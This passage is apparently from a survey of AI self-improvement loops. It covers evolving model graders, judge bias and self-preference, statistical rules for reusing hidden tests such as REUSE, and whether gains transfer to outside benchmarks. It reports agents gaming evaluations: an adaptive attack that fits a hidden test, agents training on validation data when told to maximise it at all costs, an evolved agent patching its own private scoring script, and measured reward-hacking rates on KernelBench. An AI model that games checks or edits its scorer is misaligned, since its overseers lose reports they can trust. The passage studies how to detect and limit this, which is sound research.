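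Iacob and colleagues also want loops to work on tasks that have no automatic test, such as writing research papers. People have already accepted or rejected many papers, so a developer can test an automated reviewer against those decisions and then use it to guide the writer. They insist that such human judgments remain part of the standard. Without them, the grader could drift in any direction, and a higher score would have no fixed meaning.

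The system's name combines two older ideas. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that doing so helps, and the Red Queen hypothesis holds that species must keep evolving because their competitors do. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, divide the search into periods called epochs:

1. One grader stays frozen for the whole epoch and scores every agent.
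2. Meanwhile the search produces rival graders and tests them on a fixed reference set, such as proofs that people have marked.
3. At the end of the epoch, a rival replaces the current grader only if it has a higher cautious score on this set.
4. After a replacement, the system deletes every score that depended on the old grader and rescores old agents when it needs them.

The cautious score is an estimate of the grader's accuracy, set low to allow for luck. A rival that is right on all five examples it has tried gets about 0.61, while one that is right on 90 of 100 gets about 0.84.

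A trial with a fixed reviewer supports replacing the reviewer. By the end, the reviewer agreed with human decisions on only about 78% of the reference papers, yet it accepted all 75 of the writer's validation papers, so it could no longer distinguish between writers. A fixed reference set makes successive graders comparable with each other, but Chen, Zhu and Zheng point out that the new papers or proofs those graders assess may differ from anything in the set.

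### When the system's own grader leaves the panel

The proof-writing experiment shows how much one related grader can affect a result. A panel of three model graders marked proofs for 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad on a scale from 0 to 7. The best prover that the Red Queen system found averaged 4.33, ahead of 4.07 for a pipeline that human engineers had built. One of the three graders had evolved alongside this prover. Without that grader's scores, the prover's average fell to 4.03 and the pipeline's was 4.08.

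The prover's own evolved grader gave full marks to 60% of its proofs, while the other two graders gave them to 40% and 45%. All three gave full marks to 55% of the proofs from the human-engineered pipeline. A shared bias would produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove one, because the evolved grader also agreed best with human marks on the reference set, and nobody had people mark the new proofs. With only 20 problems and standard errors of about 0.4 on the panel averages, neither ranking is secure. The other two graders were not fully independent either, since all three ran on GPT-5.5, the model the search used.

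The paper-writing result also holds when the Red Queen reviewer is left out. On average, the full four-reviewer panel accepted 21.8% of papers from a baseline loop with fixed graders and 38.8% of papers from the Red Queen writer, at a similar search cost. Without that reviewer, the averages are about 26% and 42%, so the Red Queen writer keeps most of its lead. But the remaining reviewers also ran on GPT-5.5, and their individual acceptance rates for the Red Queen writer's papers ranged from 2% to 81%. No human reviewed the papers, so the higher acceptance rate cannot establish that they were better.

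### Do model judges favour machine-written work?

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own outputs, or those of closely related models, above equally good work by others. In the paper experiment, the baseline loop's reviewer accepted 45% of the human-written test papers and between 64% and 86% of the machine-written ones, depending on the writer. Self-preference is a plausible explanation, because GPT-5.5 ran both the writers and the reviewer. But the machine-written papers may also have been better than the human ones, half of which human reviewers had rejected. Separating the two explanations would require human and machine papers of known and equal quality.

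Iacob and colleagues tried to correct the leniency by rewarding the next reviewers for rejecting machine-written papers that a displaced reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of human-written papers and about 30% of machine-written ones. It agreed with human decisions 80% of the time, compared with 88% for the baseline reviewer.

Equal acceptance rates are correct only if the two groups of papers are equally good. The method counts every acceptance of a machine-written paper by an old reviewer as a mistake, although some of those papers may have deserved acceptance. This replaces a possible bias towards machine-written text with a deliberate penalty. Only people or another independent check can show whether the penalty is the right size.

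### How to estimate lambda

To estimate λ, a developer needs a third grader as a reference, whose errors are unrelated to the development judge's bias. Chen, Zhu and Zheng suggest a program that checks the claimed property, experts whose agreement with each other the developer has measured, or a fixed set of labelled examples. The first and last systems attempt the same fresh tasks, and all three graders score the same outputs. Then:

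λ ≈ (audited gain − reference gain) / (development judge's gain − reference gain)

In the earlier example, this gives (8 − 2) / (12 − 2), or 0.6. The developer should use the judge's gain on these fresh tasks, because its gain inside the loop also includes lucky scores that the loop selected.

Checks on a grader should include outputs from after the optimisation, because a grader can look sound on ordinary work and fail on work that a loop has tuned to score well. In Zhou's experiment, the judge, Qwen3-14B, accepted correct answers 38 percentage points more often than wrong ones before training, but only 17 points more often after it. A developer who had checked the judge only on answers from before training would have missed this drop.

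The Red Queen system's coding experiment checked its graders against hidden tests. The graders were code reviewers that read patches without seeing the tests, and Iacob and colleagues compared their verdicts with the test results on patches the search had produced. The search had promoted several reviewers for better scores on a fixed reference set, yet all but the last accepted more than 80% of the failing patches. On patches that both the last reviewer and an earlier one had judged, the earlier reviewer accepted 85% of the failing patches and the last accepted 19%. The last reviewer also accepted fewer of the passing patches, 47% compared with 89%. Promotion on a fixed reference set eventually produced a reviewer that was better at telling passing patches from failing ones, but for most of the search a higher reference score gave little assurance that a reviewer would judge new patches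 correctly.

Chance can shift estimates of λ considerably. In the earlier example, the estimate would drop to 0.43 if the reference gain happened to come out at 5 instead of 2, and rise to 0.69 if it came out at −1. When the judge's bias has barely grown, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio means very little. A developer who can run the reference grader on the whole audit is better off reporting the reference gain. λ is more useful when experts can check only a sample and the developer wants to know whether a cheaper judge is safe to use on the rest. Even then, the value applies only to one agent, one pair of graders and one kind of task, and further optimisation can change it.

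Human raters can be a poor reference. Zhou cites Sharma and colleagues (2023), who found that people, like the models trained on their preferences, prefer convincing writing to correct answers. Zhou also cites Wen and colleagues (2025), who found that training on human feedback can teach a model to mislead its evaluators. If raters and the development judge both reward a confident tone, λ is above zero for the raters too. High agreement among raters doesn't rule this out, because they may all be responding to the tone.

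Giving experts enough time and tools to check the substance should help, as should hiding which system produced each output. Experts could also write their own answer or marking scheme before reading the candidate's answer, as Zhou's judges did, though Zhou tested this only on models. Executable checks also have faults, such as the spherical boundary that the kitchen robot exploited, and a loop can learn to exploit these as easily as it learns a person's taste.

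### An index that the company's own models rated

The same problem can affect measurements of AI research as a whole. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a prototype index of how much of its own AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. At AL3 Claude does large parts of a task under close direction. It "leads" at AL4, where it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

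Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings from internal records such as Slack messages. The index isn't used to choose which model to keep, so no loop selects directly for a higher figure. But the rater's errors could still grow as the work changes. More than 90% of the work in August was at AL3 or above. Suppose the rater mistook one in ten AL3 tasks for AL4 and made no other errors. The true share that Claude led would then be about 19%, not 26%. If there was less AL3 work to misread in February, the same error rate would have added much less to that month's figure, and part of the reported rise would come from the rater's errors. This error rate is hypothetical, and the actual rate could be higher or lower, or the errors could reduce the figure instead.

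BusinessToday's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work. To test the model's ratings, outside experts could rate a random sample of tasks from February and August without seeing those ratings. They should also speak to the people who supervised the work, because written records may exaggerate or omit what the AI did. Rating both months' records with the same version of the model would remove any change caused by the rater.

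Other measures depend less on a model's judgment. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics for companies and outside organisations to track, including the share of AI research spending that goes to capital. Financial records can supply much of the data for that figure, but a company might spend more on computers for reasons that have little to do with how much research its models lead.

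## How long does a hidden test stay trustworthy when it is reused?

Even an unbiased grader gives some systems lucky scores, and a loop that keeps the highest-scoring system tends to keep a lucky one. Suppose the developer of the bug-fixing agent hides 500 bugs on a server and lets the loop submit each new harness for a score. The agent never sees the bugs, and reliable programs grade the results. The scores can still become misleading, because each one gives the loop information about which harnesses happen to do well on those 500 bugs.

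### A loop in which no proposal helps

Chen, Zhu and Zheng calculate how much a loop appears to improve when none of its proposals makes any difference. Their hypothetical loop scores an initial system and then 99 proposals that are exactly as good, promoting a proposal whenever it beats the current system's score. They assume the scoring errors are independent and follow the same bell curve.

If 100 equally good systems are scored one after another, the second has a one-in-two chance of having the best score so far, the third has a one-in-three chance, and so on down to one in a hundred. These chances add up to about 4.2, which is the expected number of promotions. The final incumbent is the luckiest of the 100 systems. If the scores follow a bell curve, its score will on average be 2.51 standard deviations above the mean.

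To convert this into percentage points, suppose every version of the agent would fix 60% of all such bugs. Each version's score on 500 bugs then has a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500), or 2.2 points. The loop would record four promotions and a gain of about 5.5 points, from 60% to 65.5%, although the agent hadn't improved.

This figure is too high for most real loops, because all the candidates attempt the same 500 bugs. An unusually easy set raises every candidate's score, and luck can make one candidate look better than another only on bugs where their results differ. If any two candidates differ on 10% of the bugs, the luck specific to each has a standard deviation of about 1 point, and the apparent gain falls to about 2.5 points. The expected number of promotions stays near 4.2, apart from ties, because small lucky differences still decide which candidate wins. If luck changed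 every candidate's score by the same amount, the loop would promote nothing.

The agent also bases its proposals on earlier results, which the calculation leaves out. A developer can measure the apparent gain directly by running the same loop with shuffled feedback, or with proposals that cannot help, and seeing how much the score rises.

In the useless loop, a separate audit shows an average gain of zero if its errors average zero and nobody uses it to choose a version. In the census by Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 60% of the 90 studies tested their systems on tasks not used for any selection. The share was 45% in a smaller random sample that a person coded.

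### Luck, repetition and adaptation

In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) distinguish three causes of false promotions. One is picking the best of several candidates. If the agent proposes eight equally good harnesses in a round and their errors are independent, the highest score will be about 1.4 standard deviations too high on average.

Testing many times also produces false promotions. If the loop submits 200 useless candidates, a test that wrongly accepts 5% of them will promote ten on average. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error among all the tests. To keep the chance of any false acceptance below 5% over 200 tests, each test can have an error rate of only 0.025%. The correction also covers picking the best of several candidates, if each candidate is counted as a separate test.

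Adaptation to earlier results is harder to correct for, because standard statistical tests assume that whoever made the candidate knew nothing about the test data. Suppose a hidden test has 500 yes-or-no questions. An agent that knows nothing about the subject submits 100 rules that answer at random. Whenever a rule scores below 50%, the agent reverses that rule's answers, so every rule now scores at least 50%. It then submits the majority vote of all 100 rules.

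The combined rule will score about 64% on those 500 questions and 50% on new ones. It would still pass a significance test with a Bonferroni correction for all 101 submissions, because 64% is about six standard deviations above chance and the corrected test requires only about 3.3.

Hiding the scores slows such an attack but doesn't prevent it. Sun and colleagues prove this for an agent that learns only which candidates passed. The agent adds a random tweak to a small real improvement in each candidate, so that the candidate passes only if the tweak happens to suit the test. After enough candidates pass, the agent combines their tweaks into a candidate with no real improvement, which also passes.

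The proof covers a class of rules that promote a candidate whenever its test result exceeds a threshold. Under those rules, the threshold must rise as more candidates are promoted. This matters even when an agent isn't deliberately attacking the test, because building on whatever passed before can also accumulate details that scored well by luck.

### Limiting what the test reveals

Statisticians studied this problem before AI agents ran improvement loops. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, describe a reusable holdout, a hidden dataset that answers many questions through a procedure called Thresholdout. The analyst can use the training data freely but can query the hidden data only like this:

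1. Thresholdout calculates the model's score on both the training data and the hidden data.
2. If the two scores are close, it returns the training score.
3. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the hidden score with some random noise and deducts one unit from a budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

Suppose the threshold is 3 points and a model scores 82% on the training data. If it scores 81% on the hidden data, the analyst gets 82% and learns only that the two scores are close. If it scores 70%, the analyst gets a number near 70%, which reveals the overfitting but uses up some of the budget. Thresholdout also adds noise to the comparison.

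The guarantee comes from differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any single example can affect the answers. This limit prevents the analyst from fitting a model closely to the peculiarities of individual examples. More noise or a larger hidden dataset strengthens the protection, and a larger budget weakens it.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) addresses competitions in which each team can submit many entries and see its score on a public leaderboard. Organisers already limited the precision of scores and the rate of submission, but had little theory to guide them. The paper's method, also called the Ladder, publishes a new, rounded score only when an entry clearly beats the team's previous best. If the best is 70% and the required improvement is one point, a team whose next entry scores 70.6% still sees 70%. Most of the random rules in the yes-or-no example would also return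 no new score, so the agent couldn't tell which ones had been lucky. The Ladder aims to keep the published score of each team's best entry accurate, and it worked well on real submissions from Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions.

Kaggle divides the test data into a public part, which supplies scores during the competition, and a private part, which decides the final result. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) describes this arrangement and also cites ARC Prize, a contest based on abstract puzzles, as an example of heavy reuse. By 2024, ARC Prize had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, and its organisers acknowledged the risk of overfitting.

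If all 10,000 entries had a true score of 50% and independent errors, the best would score about 69% on a set of 100 tasks. The actual entries differed in quality and probably shared many errors, so this only illustrates how much luck can raise the top score.

### How REUSE decides a promotion

Sun and colleagues designed REUSE, or Risk-controlled Evaluation Under Sequential Evolution, for improvement loops. The developer chooses an error level, such as 5%. REUSE then guarantees that, with at least 95% probability, every promotion in the entire run is a real improvement on the population of tasks that the test represents. This requires a random sample of tasks that played no part in development. The agent may learn about the sample only through promotion decisions. A round works as follows:

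1. The agent proposes up to *K* candidates, using separate development data and earlier decisions.
2. REUSE runs each candidate and the incumbent on the same *n* hidden tasks.
3. For each candidate, it counts wins, where only the candidate succeeds, and losses, where only the incumbent does. It ignores the other tasks.
4. It calculates how often a fair coin would produce at least that many wins. This is a paired sign test.
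5. If this probability is below the current limit for any candidate, REUSE promotes the one with the largest measured gain among those that pass.
6. The agent learns only which candidate, if any, won promotion.

Suppose a candidate and the incumbent differ on 200 of 2,000 tasks, and the candidate wins 115 and loses 85. Its measured gain is 30 tasks, or 1.5 percentage points. If the two were equally likely to win each of those 200 tasks, the candidate would win at least 115 about 2% of the time, so a single test at the 5% level would accept it. REUSE rejects it because it must divide the 5% among all the comparisons that the loop could have made.

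We can count those comparisons by treating the development data and the agent's random choices as fixed. Each possible history of promotion decisions then leads to one particular set of candidates. These candidates depend on the hidden test only through that history, so REUSE can apply an ordinary statistical test to each candidate and add up the error rates.

If there were *p* promotions before round *t*, they could have occurred in C(*t* − 1, *p*) different combinations of rounds, where C counts combinations. Any of the *K* candidates could have won each time, which multiplies the number of histories by *K*ᵖ. The current round adds another *K* comparisons. With an overall error level α, each comparison gets a share δ:

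δ = α / [*t*(*t* + 1) × (*p* + 1)(*p* + 2) × C(*t* − 1, *p*) × *K*ᵖ⁺¹]

The factors *t*(*t* + 1) and (*p* + 1)(*p* + 2) divide the budget among rounds and promotion counts so that the total never exceeds α, however long the loop runs. By default, half of each δ goes to the sign test and half to a lower limit on the size of the gain. SEAL, the sealed check from the Atari experiments, also returned only accept or reject, but its standard did not become stricter as it made more decisions.

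### The smallest gain REUSE can detect

A stricter test misses more real improvements. For large samples, Sun and colleagues give the smallest gain that REUSE can reliably detect as approximately:

smallest gain = √(2*d* × ln(2/δ) / *n*)

Here *d* is the share of tasks on which the candidate and incumbent differ, and ln is the natural logarithm. For example, with 2,000 tasks, eight candidates per round, an error level of 5% and a *d* of 10%, δ in the first round is 0.05 / (2 × 2 × 8), or about 0.0016. Then ln(2/δ) is about 7.15, and the smallest detectable gain is √(0.2 × 7.15 / 2,000), or about 2.7 percentage points.

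By round 100, three promotions could have occurred in 156,849 combinations of rounds. With eight possible winners for each promotion, there are about 80 million possible histories. The share δ falls to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶, ln(2/δ) rises to 36.2, and the smallest detectable gain is 6.0 points.

The exact sign test is slightly more lenient than this approximation. If results differ on exactly 200 tasks, a candidate needs 123 wins in the first round, a measured gain of 2.3 points, and 157 wins in round 100, a gain of 5.7 points.

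A developer can detect smaller gains by using the development data to choose one candidate and testing it only when it looks clearly better. The table uses the approximate formula with a 5% error level and assumes that results differ on 10% of tasks.

| Situation | Smallest detectable gain with 2,000 tasks | Tasks needed to detect a one-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| First test, eight candidates | 2.7 points | 14,300 |
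| Test 100, after three promotions, eight candidates | 6.0 points | 72,400 |
| Fourth test, after two promotions, one candidate | 3.2 points | 20,500 |

### REUSE in a live loop

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on predicting from map data whether a patch of forest has a particular type of tree cover. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proposed up to eight changes per round to the settings of a standard classifier. They ran each promotion rule with 30 random seeds, for 200 rounds per run. They measured real improvement on 50,000 examples that none of the rules could use, and called a promotion false if accuracy on those examples did not rise.

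The table gives the results for several of the rules when the reused test had 2,000 examples. The last column is the gain on the reused test minus the gain on the 50,000 other examples.

| Promotion rule | False promotions | Final gain (points) | Overstatement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the incumbent; highest score wins | 75 of 390 (19.2%) | 7.04 | 0.43 |
| Edit one of the four best versions; highest score wins | 89 of 429 (20.7%) | 6.72 | 0.47 |
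| Require each winner to pass a test at the 5% level | 4 of 193 (2.1%) | 6.45 | 0.31 |
| Bonferroni correction for 1,600 tests | 0 of 38 | 2.35 | 0.21 |
| REUSE | 0 of 97 | 7.02 | 0.05 |

REUSE avoided false promotions without lowering the final gain, whereas the Bonferroni rule rejected so many candidates that its final gain was much smaller. With 10,000 test examples, neither rule made a false promotion, and the difference in final gain mostly disappeared (7.19 points for REUSE and 6.90 for Bonferroni).

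The simplest rule, which promotes the candidate with the highest score, ended with a classifier as good as REUSE's at both test sizes. Its worst promotion on the smaller test lost only 0.89 points, and later gains made up for such losses. In this experiment, REUSE provided a reliable record of which changes had helped, but not a better classifier.

The experiment also provides little evidence about how REUSE performs when the hidden test is used heavily. The agent had a separate development set of 20,000 examples and submitted a candidate only when it already looked better there. In ten more runs under the default settings, REUSE used the hidden test only about four times per run. A variant that tested one candidate in every round made no false promotions either, but with 2,000 examples it averaged one promotion per run instead of 3.2.

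In another experiment, Sun and colleagues cut the development set to 500 examples and let weaker candidates through to a hidden test of 10,000. REUSE rejected all nine candidates that had no real gain. A version that promoted every submission made six false promotions in ten runs. These results support the test itself, but they all come from one tabular classification task. If we treat the promotions as independent, zero false promotions out of 97 is also compatible with a true rate of about 3%.

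REUSE can also give a guaranteed minimum gain from the hidden test alone. With 2,000 examples, adding up the lower limits for each promotion guaranteed an average gain of only 0.92 points. Comparing the final system directly with the first guaranteed 3.10 points, because the direct comparison allows for chance once instead of at every promotion. The measured gain was 7.02 points, so a developer without a fresh audit could prove less than half of the improvement.

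### Why reused benchmarks often hold up

In that experiment, selecting the highest-scoring candidate from up to 1,600 overstated the final gain by less than half a point. Older studies of heavily reused benchmarks also found less overfitting than the worst-case theory allows.

In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) collected new test images for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures whose original test images researchers had used for years to choose models. The new images were as similar as possible to the old ones, but accuracy fell by 4% to 10% for a broad range of models. Newer models, which had higher original scores, lost less. If reuse had caused the drop, they should have lost the most, because researchers developed them after more rounds of testing on the old images.

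The same team found a similar pattern on a larger image benchmark in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). Models ranked in almost exactly the same order on the new test, and each point gained on the old test corresponded to more than one point on the new one. The old scores overestimated accuracy on new images but recorded real progress.

Roelofs and colleagues (2019) compared public and final rankings in more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes public scores as a remarkably good guide to the private rankings, even when thousands of teams compete.

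Similarity between models is one explanation. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) found that image classifiers make highly similar predictions, and showed in theory and experiment that this keeps a test set trustworthy for longer. If all candidates benefit equally from luck on the test, that luck doesn't affect which one the loop selects, as in the loop with useless proposals.

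### Research agents and short recipes

AI agents can test ideas much faster than people, so they might overfit more. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) examined this risk in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, using Claude-based agents that trained models on eight datasets, including tables, images and text. The agents ran up to several hundred experiments per task and received a validation score after each one. On all eight datasets, these scores stayed close to scores on data the agents never used.

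Bertran and colleagues suspected that successful methods are too simple to contain much information about particular test examples. To check this, they had another agent compress each successful method into a recipe of at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). A fresh agent then received the recipe and the training data, but no validation data or scores. It came within 5% of the original validation result, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases. With a blank recipe, fresh agents reached only about the level of the first experiment, so most of the improvement came from the recipes.

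However, a short recipe doesn't guarantee an accurate score, because even 32 tokens allow an enormous number of possible messages. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 5,000 validation examples, the formula that Bertran and colleagues use guarantees accuracy only to within 19 points. They acknowledge that this guarantee is loose, because agents write in a much narrower technical shorthand.

The researchers also replaced the scores with a single bit showing whether the agent had beaten its previous best. On all eight datasets, agents with this feedback did as well as those with full scores, or slightly better. The guarantee for these runs is based on the number of possible histories, much as in REUSE. With 5,000 examples, 50 submissions and seven improvements, it limits the error to 2.4 points for the first version and 4.7 for the last. On the five classification tasks, validation scores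 differed from scores on separate data by 0 to 1.9 points.

The same agents overfitted badly when they could read the validation data. Bertran and colleagues told them to maximise validation performance at all costs, and made some of the datasets smaller or noisier. The agents then trained on the validation examples. In 38 of 102 cases, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on separate data. Fresh agents with a 128-token recipe could not reproduce the advantage in any of those 38 cases, but they also fell short in six of the other 64. Failing to reproduce a result from a short recipe is therefore a useful warning of overfitting, though sometimes a false alarm.

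These findings are compatible with a false-promotion rate of 20%. Bertran and colleagues asked whether a loop's overall progress was real, and they allowed the reproduced result to be up to 5% worse. For a model with 80% accuracy, that is 4 percentage points, more than many single promotions gain. A loop can make large real gains while promoting many changes that do nothing or slightly reduce performance. A small overstatement of the overall gain may not matter for a claim about the final product. It matters more if the developer wants to know which changes helped, or if each change has its own drawbacks or risks.

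### When to replace the test

Much of this reassuring evidence comes from tests with thousands of examples, but tests for agents are often much smaller. Suppose the bug-fixing agent's developer uses REUSE with 200 hidden bugs and submits one candidate at a time. Each candidate's results differ from the incumbent's on 20 bugs. To pass the first test, a candidate must beat the incumbent on at least 16 of those 20, a gain of six percentage points. By the tenth test, after three promotions, even winning all 20 would not be enough, so a candidate could pass only if its results differed from the incumbent's on more bugs.

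A developer can calculate these limits before the loop starts and plan to replace the hidden tasks when the smallest detectable gain exceeds the gains the loop still produces. The decision history starts over with new tasks, but a guarantee for the whole run requires dividing the error level among the successive task sets. If the agent gains access to the hidden files, the developer should replace the tasks immediately, because the agent may then know things that the count of decision histories doesn't cover.

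The agent's underlying model may also have memorised some test examples during its original training. Neither REUSE nor single-bit feedback accounts for this memorisation. Bertran and colleagues saw no clear sign of it in their experiments but could not rule it out, and they suggest testing on data collected after the model's training ended.

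## Do the gains carry over to new tasks and new data?

A promotion rule such as REUSE can show that a gain is real for tasks like those in its hidden test. If the hidden bugs come from the same open-source projects as the development bugs, a harness that passes will fix more bugs in those projects. But customers have other projects, and most of the bugs they will want fixed don't exist yet. To find out whether the gain extends to those projects and future bugs, the developer has to test on data less like the data that guided the loop.

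### Four steps away from the development data

1. Fresh samples from the same source. The 200 held-out bugs from the first example belong here if they come from the same projects as the 100 development bugs and chance decided which bugs went into which set. A gain on them shows that the loop did more than fit its harness to the other 100. Related items have to stay together, because if two reports of the same fault end up on opposite sides of the split, the agent will already have met a test bug in development.
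2. New tasks of the same kind. These are bugs from projects that supplied none of the development bugs, ideally from a different collector. A gain here shows that the harness doesn't depend on habits of the original projects, such as their programming language or style of test.
3. A new domain. The agent might have to speed up slow programs instead of repairing broken ones. A gain supports the claim that the loop found something general, such as a better way to keep track of failed attempts. The developer should name the domain in advance, since anyone who tries ten domains can report the two that worked.
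4. Material created after the system was fixed. The developer freezes the agent, publishes a fingerprint of its code and waits for people to report new bugs. Neither the loop nor the underlying model can have seen these bugs, provided the model's training also ended before they appeared. A gain here can't come from memorised answers.

These differences can occur separately. For example, a bug reported next month in one of the original projects is new only in its date.

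At each step, the original and final harnesses should attempt the same tasks. Suppose the final harness fixes 80% of the development bugs but only 50% of bugs from new projects. It is still an improvement if the original harness fixes 40% of those new bugs. Similarly, every model was less accurate on the new CIFAR-10 images, but there was no sign that the newer models had stopped being more accurate than the older ones.

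### Four outside tests of a research agent

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, tested a loop on both new tasks and a new domain. Their system, AIDE², rewrites the code of a research agent. That agent receives a program and a measure of its quality, then edits the program until it has spent a fixed budget. AIDE² uses separate scores for the agent's work and for promotion:

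1. While the agent works on a task, it sees a public score for each attempt.
2. When it hands in a solution, AIDE² scores that solution on private data. The average over all tasks is the agent's private grade.
3. A second agent reads the earlier versions and their private grades, then rewrites the incumbent.
4. The rewrite wins promotion if its private grade is higher.

An agent therefore can't be promoted just by fitting the public scores. But the private grades determined promotions and guided later rewrites, so they were part of the feedback used in development.

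The main run tried 99 rewrites over eight days and promoted seven, and the private grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The number of promotions is weak evidence by itself, since the loop described earlier would promote about four of 99 useless proposals. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites.

The final agent's code also changed the grading of one task by patching its private scoring script, which would otherwise crash on every test case if a single case failed. Srikanth and colleagues describe the patch as a repair, not an exploit, but it may account for some of the rise in the private grade. An agent that can patch a scorer might also be able to weaken one.

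Four external benchmarks, which never affected promotion, provide better evidence. ALE-Bench uses optimisation problems from programming contests, MLE-Bench uses machine-learning competitions, and FML-Bench uses research code. These three resemble the work in the loop but share no tasks with it. The fourth, based on WeatherBench 2, tested the agent in a new domain, where it had to improve the core of a physics-based weather model. The table gives average scores, with one standard error after each ±.

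| Benchmark | Tasks and runs per task | Starting agent | Agent from step 47 | Final agent | Human-engineered agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | 10 tasks, 10 runs | 1536 ± 33 | 1713 ± 26 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench | 22 tasks, 3 runs | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-Bench | 18 tasks, 3 runs | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
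| WeatherBench 2 | 1 task, 3 runs | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

The final agent beat the starting agent on all four benchmarks. On the first three, the difference was more than three times its standard error. Most of the improvement had occurred by step 47, and the two later promotions clearly helped only on ALE-Bench.

The final agent's lead over the human-engineered agent is clear only on ALE-Bench, where the human-engineered agent did no better than the starting one. On MLE-Bench and FML-Bench, the differences are small enough to be due to chance. The weather result is a large gain in reliability on a single problem. Both evolved agents found the same kind of solution in all three runs, while the other two agents each found a comparable one at most once.

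Shorter prompts help explain why the gains carried over. The starting agent put its whole history into most prompts, while the final agent used a short summary, which made a typical prompt between seven and about fifty times shorter, depending on the benchmark. When cost is the limit, shorter prompts leave money for more attempts on any task. Part of the gain therefore came from correcting a weakness in a deliberately simple starting agent. The new harness helped other models too, although on MLE-Bench its gain with Claude Fable 5 was within one standard error.

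Srikanth and colleagues also tested for reward hacking on KernelBench, where agents write faster code for graphics processors. The agents tried to speed up each piece of code in isolation, and the researchers then used the code to train real models. They counted code as reward hacking if it was more than 2% faster in isolation but lost over half of that advantage in training, or crashed. The rate fell from 55% to 39% at step 47 and 32% for the final agent. The human-engineered agent's rate was 39%.

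Those rates come from 38 combinations of code and model, so the final agent's advantage over the human-engineered one amounts to about three cases. Srikanth and colleagues give no error bars. Their definition also includes honest optimisations that don't work in training. The final agent's prompts remind the model that its score will depend on private data, which may have helped, but the researchers could not tell which rewrites lowered the rate.

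All the researchers work at Weco AI, the company that makes the human-engineered agent, so they have a stake in both the new method and the strength of the baseline. They tested only the main run's agents on the external benchmarks. If an outside group tested the final agents from all three runs, we would know more about how often the loop produces gains that transfer.

### Why a smaller gain can still be real

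The Mendel Gödel Machine is a coding agent whose gains shrank on outside tasks. It edits its own harness after comparing its attempts at different tasks, or its attempt at one task with another agent's. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran it on 60 programming exercises from the Polyglot benchmark, and its score rose from 50.8% to 93.2%. It scored 93.3% on the full set of 225 exercises, so it did about as well on Polyglot exercises it hadn't used to improve itself.

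Liu and colleagues then froze the harness and tested it on two benchmarks of repairs to real software projects. The score rose from 16.7% to 26.7% on SWE-bench Pro and from 41.7% to 55.0% on SWE-bench Multilingual.

Points on different tests aren't equivalent, so a smaller point gain on SWE-bench Pro doesn't necessarily mean that most of the 42-point improvement disappeared. The evolved agent solved 83% more Polyglot exercises than the original and 60% more SWE-bench Pro tasks, which makes the two gains look similar. But the share of earlier failures that the agent now solves is 86% on Polyglot and 12% on SWE-bench Pro. Neither measure is the correct one, so a developer should report the scores before and after on each test, not only a ratio of gains.

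The same improvement in a skill can also produce different gains on different tasks. Suppose that to fix a bug, an agent must find the faulty file and then write a correct change, and a new harness raises its chance of writing a correct change from 60% to 80%. In the development projects, the agent always finds the file, so its success rate rises by the full 20 points. In larger, unfamiliar projects, it finds the file only 30% of the time, so its success rate rises from 18% to 24%, a gain of only six points.

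The external gain can also be smaller because part of the development score was luck, which doesn't carry over to new tasks. In the earlier example, the gain fell from 20 points on the development bugs to six on held-out bugs, but the six points may be a sound estimate of real progress.

Luck can affect the external tests as well. If the SWE-bench Pro test also had 60 tasks, the gain corresponds to six more solved tasks. That could mean that the two versions differed on ten tasks, with the new harness solving eight and the old one solving two. If each version were equally likely to win each of those ten tasks, the new one would win at least eight about 5% of the time. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could do only a few independent runs.

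They also tested an earlier method, HGM, which gained 27.1 points on the 60 Polyglot exercises and 1.6 on SWE-bench Multilingual but lost 3.4 on SWE-bench Pro. The loss is small enough to be chance, but the two SWE-bench results together give little sign that HGM's improvement carried over to repairing real projects.

Switching to a different model can make a test look more independent than it is if the tasks stay the same. Liu and colleagues took a harness that had evolved on 60 tasks from another benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, and ran it on those same tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It scored 75%, compared with 45% for the original harness. This is good evidence that the harness works with another model, but little evidence that it works on new tasks.

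### When further rounds stop helping

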